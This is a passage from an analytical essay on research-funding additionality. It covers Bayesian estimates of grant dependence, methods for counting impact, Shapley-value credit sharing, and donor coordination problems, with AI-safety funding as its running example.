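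Carter and colleagues conclude that development banks should stop giving yes-or-no verdicts and state how likely each investment is to be additional. They suggest a range, such as 60 to 80%, that becomes narrower as the evidence improves. When they wrote, they knew of four institutions that already rated expected additionality on a scale. (One was CDC Group, the British government's development bank, where Carter was director of research. An institution that cannot prove its additionality has an interest in this argument, but the simulations support it.)

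Estimating a probability also keeps a funder from rejecting everything uncertain. Carter points out that a bank that turns away ten deals, each with a 50% chance of being additional, can expect to lose five additional investments. He considers failing to act worse than acting unnecessarily. His argument is less convincing for a foundation. A development bank usually invests on commercial terms and hopes to get its money back, but a foundation doesn't get a grant back and could have spent the money on something with better odds.

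Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns clues into a number. Let $A$ mean that a project would not have happened within the horizon without the grant, and let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be two pieces of evidence. Then

$$P(A \mid E_1,E_2) = \frac{P(A)\,P(E_1 \mid A)\,P(E_2 \mid A)}{P(A)\,P(E_1 \mid A)\,P(E_2 \mid A) + P(\bar{A})\,P(E_1 \mid \bar{A})\,P(E_2 \mid \bar{A})}$$

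where $\bar{A}$ means that the project would have happened anyway.

In an invented example, a foundation starts at 50% for a study of deception. It then finds that the laboratory posted a preprint on the topic before the funding call. It expects to find such a preprint for 30% of projects that needed the grant and 70% of those that didn't, so the probability falls to 30%. Next it learns that two other funders had refused the project. It expects that for 60% of projects that needed the grant and 20% of those that didn't. With both clues, the calculation is

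$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.09}{0.16} \approx 56\%$$

The two clues nearly cancel out, and the foundation ends up only slightly more confident than it began.

The foundation can estimate these inputs if it has tracked what its near-miss applicants went on to do. Suppose 20 of 40 carried out their projects without the grant, which gives the starting figure of 50%. If 14 of those 20 had an earlier preprint, as did 6 of the 20 who gave up, these shares give the 70% and 30%.

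Multiplying the clues assumes that they are independent once we know whether the project needed the grant, which may be wrong. If the two funders refused because the preprint had already answered the main question, their refusals are poor evidence that the project depended on the money. Raising the 20% to 40% to allow for this lowers the result from 56% to 39%. The result also depends on the starting probability. With the original clues, a foundation that starts at 30% ends at 36%, and one that starts at 70% ends at 75%. Reporting that range would be more honest than reporting 56% alone.

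The same method can divide "would have happened anyway" into accelerated and relabeled work. Suppose the foundation splits its initial 50% for that possibility equally between the two. The probability of an earlier preprint is 70% in both cases. Two refusals are more likely for accelerated work, which was waiting for money (35%), than for relabeled work, which was already under way (5%). After both clues, the probability of new work is still 56%, and the other 44% is about 38% for accelerated work and 5% for relabeled work (the two don't add up to 44% because of rounding). To learn more about this grant, the foundation should find out how long the laboratory would have had to wait.

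## Which outcomes count as impact

A funder that has estimated how likely a grant was to produce new, accelerated or relabeled work still has to decide how much credit to take for each. It can count only new work, count any change the grant made, or add up the value of all the changes and subtract the value of whatever the grant displaced. For the same grants, one method can give a total more than twice as large as another.

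### Three ways to count

Counting only new work is the strictest method and follows the causal definition that Carter and colleagues use. The best argument for it is that almost every grant changes something about a project, so a funder that counts any improvement can claim impact for nearly every grant. The strict method also suits a small foundation among larger ones, because it directs money to research that the others will not pay for. Its drawback is that it gives full credit to a trivial new paper but none to a grant that brings an important result forward by a year.

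Under the 2018 framework of the Multilateral Development Banks, any change that matters to the project counts, including greater speed and better design. This fits what grants usually do. More than half of the firms in the Austrian survey expected to revise their projects if they were refused money, and a strict count would ignore those revisions.

The banks set some limits on which improvements count. Helping a client meet environmental standards qualifies if it is likely to make the project perform better, if the client could not meet the standards alone, or if the standards exceed what local law and custom require. Similarly, a foundation could take credit for making a laboratory publish its code only if the laboratory would otherwise have kept the code private. But under a yes-or-no test, a small improvement still gets the same credit as a large one.

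Adding up net value, as British officials do with their appraisal formula, avoids both problems because it counts each change by its value. It is also the only one of the three methods that can show a grant did more harm than good. But it is the hardest to apply, because someone has to estimate the value of research that never took place.

In an invented example, a foundation spends £10 million, and each £1 million pays for research worth one unit. Some of the work is accelerated by six months, and under the deadline model described earlier, that acceleration is worth 9.5% of the work's full value. Some is relabeled, and the new title attracts a few more readers, which makes the work 5% more valuable.

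| Money spent | What the grants did | Net value per unit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| £3 million | Produced new work and displaced nothing | 1 | 3 |
| £1.5 million | Produced new work but displaced research worth 60% as much | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| £3 million | Brought work forward by six months | 0.095 | 0.285 |
| £2.5 million | Relabeled work that gained some readers | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| **£10 million** | | | **4.01** |

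The gross total is 10 units. If any change in the research counts in full, the foundation can claim 7.5, since only the relabeled research stayed the same. The banks' wording also covers improvements in a project's impact, so a foundation that interpreted it broadly could count the extra readers and claim all 10. The net value is 4.0. If only new work that displaced nothing counts, the total is 3. Depending on the method, one unit of impact cost £1 million, £1.3 million, £2.5 million or £3.3 million, so a donor comparing two foundations needs to know which method each uses.

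The net total depends heavily on the values that go into it, even when the researchers do exactly the same things. If the displaced research was making AI systems more dangerous, and each unit of it had a value of −0.5, stopping it was a benefit. The 1.5 units of new work then count for 2.25, and the net total rises from 4.0 to 5.7. If instead the accelerated work met a deadline that it would otherwise have missed, it counts in full, and the original total of 4.0 rises to 6.7.

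Funders should choose grants by net value, because it measures what they care about. But if a funder reports only a net total, readers have to accept all of its judgments about value. It should also publish the quantities in the first two columns, so that readers who value the displaced research differently can recalculate the total.

### When additional work is worthless or harmful

A project can be entirely additional and still be of no use to anyone. For example, a laboratory may decline to fund a study from its own reserves because its staff think the question is unimportant. If a foundation then pays for the study, the question's unimportance explains both why the study is additional and why it is worth little.

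In *Additionality of EU framework programmes*, Luukkonen classifies publicly funded research by its strategic value and by how additional the support seems to be. Evaluators tend to treat some of the resulting combinations as successes and others as failures, but Luukkonen questions whether they should do so routinely. Funding research central to a laboratory's plans may look like a failure because the laboratory would have done the work anyway, but the grant could still have made the work better or faster.

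The European Union's Fifth Framework Programme shows why funders need to look at both additionality and project risk. *Trying to capture additionality in Framework Programme 5* (Polt and Streicher, 2005) reports that most participants showed substantial input and behavioral additionality, but that the program had also funded many low-risk projects. Low-risk research can be worth doing, but it is odd for a public program to fund so much of it, and evaluators who looked only at additionality would not have noticed.

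An additional project can also cost more than it is worth. Carter (2021), in *The economics of development finance*, notes that development banks can induce private investment with concessional finance, meaning money on easier terms than the market's, but that doing so is not necessarily good value.

Harmful projects can be the most additional, because careful funders refuse them. Suppose ten foundations independently consider a proposal to publish a tool that automates attacks on the safeguards of AI models, and that the tool would help attackers more than defenders. If each foundation has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the proposal worth funding, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If only one does, its grant will pass any test of additionality, since the other nine have refused. Refusals from other funders are good evidence that a project depends on the grant, but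 they are also a reason to ask why those funders refused.

### Weighing dependence against value

Carter and colleagues combine dependence and value in one expression. Let $\Omega$ be the value a project has no matter who pays for it, $\Delta$ the value of this funder's improvements to it (the value additionality), and $\pi$ the probability that the project depends on the funder.

With the grant, the world gets $\Omega + \Delta$. Without it, the project goes ahead with probability $1-\pi$ and is then worth $\Omega$, so the expected value is $(1-\pi)\Omega$. The expected value of the grant is the difference:

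$$\Omega + \Delta - (1-\pi)\Omega = \Delta + \pi\Omega$$

A funder's improvement to a project counts in full because the funder causes it whether or not the project would have gone ahead anyway. The rest of the project's value counts only to the extent that the project depended on the funder.

A foundation can use this to choose between two grants of the same size. Grant A would pay for a modest study that almost certainly depends on the foundation, with $\pi$ at 0.9, $\Omega$ at 4 and $\Delta$ at 0. Grant B would pay for a more valuable study that another funder may well support, with $\pi$ at 0.4 and $\Omega$ at 10. The foundation could also persuade an AI developer to share data with Grant B's laboratory, so $\Delta$ is 1.

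Grant A is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and grant B is worth 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.0. A foundation that funds only projects that are more likely than not to depend on its support (a pass mark of $\pi = 0.5$) would reject B and choose A, the less valuable grant.

The foundation can make this choice without a precise estimate of $\pi$. Grant B is better as long as its $\pi$ is above 0.26, so an estimate of 0.3 to 0.5 is precise enough. The estimate of $\Omega$ matters just as much. If B's study is actually worth 5, the grant is worth 3.0 and A is the better choice.

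The expression leaves out displaced research. If the study would have gone ahead anyway, the same people would have left their other work to do it, so the loss counts only with probability $\pi$. If the people on study B would give up research worth 4, the grant is worth 1 + 0.4 × (10 − 4) = 3.4, which is slightly less than A. The expression also ignores delay. If the other funder would have paid six months later, B gains another 0.6 × 0.095 × 10, or about 0.6. A full account would also add the value of whatever the other funder does with money it no longer needs. This favors B too, because B is more likely to free some of that funder's money.

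A pass mark, like the development banks' threshold, still helps protect a funder from its staff's enthusiasm. Without one, a high value can make up for a low $\pi$, so a program officer who loves a project can rescue it by exaggerating its value, and nobody can easily prove her wrong. A research foundation can get much of the same protection by having different people estimate $\pi$ and $\Omega$. The banks do something similar, since the team behind a project argues that it is additional and others in the bank check the claim. If a foundation wants a pass mark, it should set one low enough to exclude only projects that almost certainly have the money already.

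### Sharing credit among funders

When several funders pay for one project, each can work out how much difference its own money made, but these amounts need not add up to the value of the project.

If two foundations share the cost of a project that either would have funded in full, each has a counterfactual impact of zero, because the other would have paid for everything. Yet the project exists only because somebody funded it. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at roughly the same time. Each would have invented it without the other, so by this measure neither contributed anything.

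If a project needed both of its funders, each can claim its full value. In another of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob each give $1,000 to a project that costs $2,000 and is worth 15 units. The project needs both gifts to happen, so each claims 15 units and together they claim 30.

A small change in the budget a project needs can determine whether each funder can claim credit for all of it or none of it. Suppose five foundations each give £2 million to a new research institute. If the institute needed all £10 million to open, each foundation can claim credit for the whole institute. If it could have done the same work with £8 million, none of them can claim any credit.

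Sempere proposes the *Shapley value*, a method of sharing credit from the theory of cooperative games. It imagines the funders joining one at a time, notes how much each adds on joining, and averages this over every possible order. For funder $i$ among $n$ funders,

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\left[v(S_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i^R)\right]$$

Here $R$ is one of the $n!$ possible orders, $S_i^R$ is the group that joined before $i$ in that order, and $v(S)$ is the value that a group $S$ can produce without the others. In Alice and Bob's project, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds 15, so each gets 7.5. Each of the five foundations gets credit for a fifth of the institute, whether the institute needed £10 million or £8 million.

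The method can also account for what a funder would otherwise have done. Sempere adapts an example in which the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) spends $1 million on bed nets, which leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something half as valuable. Measured in dollars' worth of bed nets, AMF alone produces $1 million of value, Gates alone $200,000, and the two together $1.4 million.

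| Order of joining | AMF adds | Gates adds |
|---|---|---|
| AMF, then Gates | $1.0 million | $0.4 million |
| Gates, then AMF | $1.2 million | $0.2 million |
| **Average** | **$1.1 million** | **$0.3 million** |

The averages add up to the $1.4 million that the two funders produced. The funders' counterfactual impacts are $1.2 million and $0.4 million, which add up to $1.6 million, $0.2 million more than the funders produced.

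The Shapley value is the only method of sharing credit that has four properties. The shares add up to the total, funders with equivalent roles get equal shares, a funder that never makes a difference gets nothing, and a funder's credit for two separate pieces of work is the sum of its credit for each.

Sempere argues that funders should also use Shapley values to decide what to support. In his example, twenty people can either work together on a project worth 100 units, which fails if any of them is missing, or each do a separate project worth 10. If each person considers only their own counterfactual impact, they credit themselves with 100 units for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so they all join and produce 100 in total. If they use Shapley values, each person's share of the joint project is only 5, so they work separately and produce 200.

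The Shapley value can also be used to assign blame when many people do the same harm. Sempere imagines ten people who each replicate the language model GPT-2 and release it, when the first release alone does 10 million units of damage. Each can truthfully say that the other nine would have done it anyway, but each one's share of the blame under the Shapley value is 1 million units.

Funders often have to decide after others have committed their money, and dividing credit this way can then lead them to the worse choice. Suppose Bob has paid his $1,000 and cannot get it back. Alice can either finish their joint project, which produces 15 units, or support another that produces 10. The division above gives her 7.5 units of credit for the first and 10 for the second, so if she chooses by credit, she will support the second, which produces 5 fewer units.

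Defenders of the method reply that Alice has applied it wrongly. Bob no longer has a decision to make, so his payment is part of the situation Alice faces. She is then the only person in the calculation, and with one person the Shapley value equals the counterfactual. This is a good answer, but it means that Alice needed the counterfactual to choose.

Funders often cannot tell whether other funders' decisions are final. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that hardly any are, because large funders meet repeatedly and adjust to one another's grants. In its example, three teams are working on a vaccine, each with an independent 50% chance of success. A team that assumes the other two will try anyway calculates a 12.5% chance that it alone will succeed. These chances add up to 37.5% across the three teams, but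 the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. If all three drop out because they consider 12.5% too low, there will be no vaccine.

Sharing the credit does not always lead to the right number of teams either. In an example from the comments on that post, a vaccine is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2. The expected net value is 2 with one team, 2 with two teams, and 1 with three. Three teams splitting the credit equally each get a Shapley value of 1/3. Since this is positive, a team that compares it with doing nothing will join, and the three together will do worse than one would have done alone. Comparing it with other uses of the money would help, but agreeing that one team should stop would be simpler.

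The shares also depend on how the evaluator groups the participants. In an example from Sempere with invented numbers, a government vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity's reminders persuade another 500,000 to come. If the government counts as one participant, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations. If the evaluator counts ten government agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000. A foundation's credit for a research project would shrink in the same way if the evaluator listed the university, the department and the supervisor separately.

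Counterfactuals are therefore better for choosing the next grant, and Shapley values are better for dividing credit after a joint project. In the Alignment Project, for example, if OpenAI's money paid for the last projects on the list, its counterfactual impact is the value of those projects, which are presumably the weakest that won. Its Shapley value would be higher because it averages over every order in which the funders could have contributed, including those in which OpenAI's money came first and paid for the best projects. OpenAI should use its counterfactual impact to decide whether to contribute again, but all the contributors could use Shapley values to report their shares without counting any project twice.

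### What happens when additionality decides who gets money

Applicants and other funders may change their behavior once they know that a foundation selects for additionality. The foundation can limit the harm by changing how it runs its calls for proposals, though each change has a drawback.

A call that favors projects dependent on its funding will attract and select some that no other funder wants. Suppose ten proposals compete for five equal grants. Five are worth 8 units each, and each has a 60% chance of support from another funder. The other five are worth 2 units each and have no chance of other funding. Ranking by $\pi$ selects the five weaker proposals and adds 10 units, while ranking by $\pi\Omega$ selects the five stronger ones and adds an expected 16.

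The remedy is to judge merit first. One group of reviewers can score the proposals without knowing who else might pay, and reject those below a minimum score. A second group can then estimate $\pi$ for the rest, and the foundation can rank them by $\Delta + \pi\Omega$. This takes more of the reviewers' time, and applicants wait longer for an answer. The minimum will also exclude some good but unusual proposals that most reviewers undervalue, and those are among the most likely to depend on a single willing funder.

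Applicants also have a reason to hide other offers. Carter, in *Wanted*, notes that in development finance, entrepreneurs know whether private investors would back them but will not reveal it if the development bank offers better terms. A researcher who tells one foundation that another is interested likewise lowers her own score. She may even stop applying elsewhere to look dependent on the first foundation. Her project then does depend on it, but only because of its selection rule, and the field may lose money that another funder would have provided.

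Carter looked for solutions in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to get people to reveal what they know. A bank could hold an auction to find the smallest subsidy that would make a project viable. If private investors would finance the project at market rates, the auction would show this. But no entrepreneur would volunteer for a process designed to give them the worst possible terms, and researchers would probably avoid a similar call for proposals if they could apply elsewhere.

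The other possibility is *screening*, in which the terms are unattractive to anyone who doesn't need the money. Carter later wrote that development banks already do this by charging commercial prices, so firms that don't need their support see no advantage in it. That may be too optimistic, since Carter and colleagues point out that some banks charge more than the market and could still crowd out private lenders, because their loans come with benefits such as protection from political interference.

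A grant has no price, so a research funder would have to screen applicants with burdensome conditions. These would also deter the small groups that most need the money, because they have the fewest staff to handle them. It would be better to stop penalizing applicants who report other funding. A foundation could invite each applicant to propose an optional extension to the project, approve it along with the main proposal, and promise that a winner who reports another award can spend the grant on the extension instead. The foundation would then fund some second-choice work, and reviewers would have to read two budgets, but applicants could keep looking for other money without risking the grant. They would still need assurance that reporting an offer before the decision would not count against them.

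Selecting for additionality can also make funders wait for each other. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014) describes two donors who are each willing to fill the same charity's funding gap but would rather the other did. Both therefore have a reason to hide their plans and delay. *Philanthropic coordination* points out that if each instead counts on the other to pay, the charity may get nothing.

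Donors do seem to reason like this. *Solving donation coordination problems*, another forum post, discusses a poll in which about half of respondents said such reasoning had at least partly influenced them. The organization raising the money expected the delay to take up perhaps a month of staff time.

In one GiveWell case, how much a gift added depended on when the donor disclosed it. A donor told GiveWell of a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that GiveWell recommended. GiveWell thought SCI should raise $6.3 million in total, while the donor preferred $8.3 million. If GiveWell had fully used this information, it would have recommended $1 million less to other donors. SCI would have ended with $6.3 million, and the gift would have added nothing. If the donor had kept quiet until everyone else had given, SCI would have ended with $7.3 million, and the gift would have added the full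 $1 million. GiveWell chose a target of $6.8 million, halfway between those two totals, so that the donor would not regret having been honest.

A large funder can also announce its grants early. Good Ventures, a foundation that GiveWell advises, expected to give more to the recommended charities than all individual donors combined. If it had waited until the end of the year, it could have topped up each charity to exactly the total GiveWell wanted, but individual donors' choices among the charities would then have made no difference. It announced its grants before the main giving season instead. But a funder that announces early can't adjust to what others do, and may pay for something they would have covered.

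The large funder can also discourage waiting by committing to a fixed share of each gap, so that it doesn't give less when a small donor gives more. The charity may then fall short if the other donors don't provide the rest. Hoffman, in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, also objects that this treats other donors as opponents before they have done anything uncooperative, and that a fair share should reflect Good Ventures' much greater size.

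*Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) explains that fixed shares don't entirely prevent displacement either, because a gap can carry over into the next year. If the large funder pays half of the remaining gap each year, a small donor's $100 this year makes next year's gap $100 smaller, and the large funder then gives $50 less. A research foundation could avoid this by fixing its contribution for the whole life of a project, but would then have less money for better proposals that arrive later.
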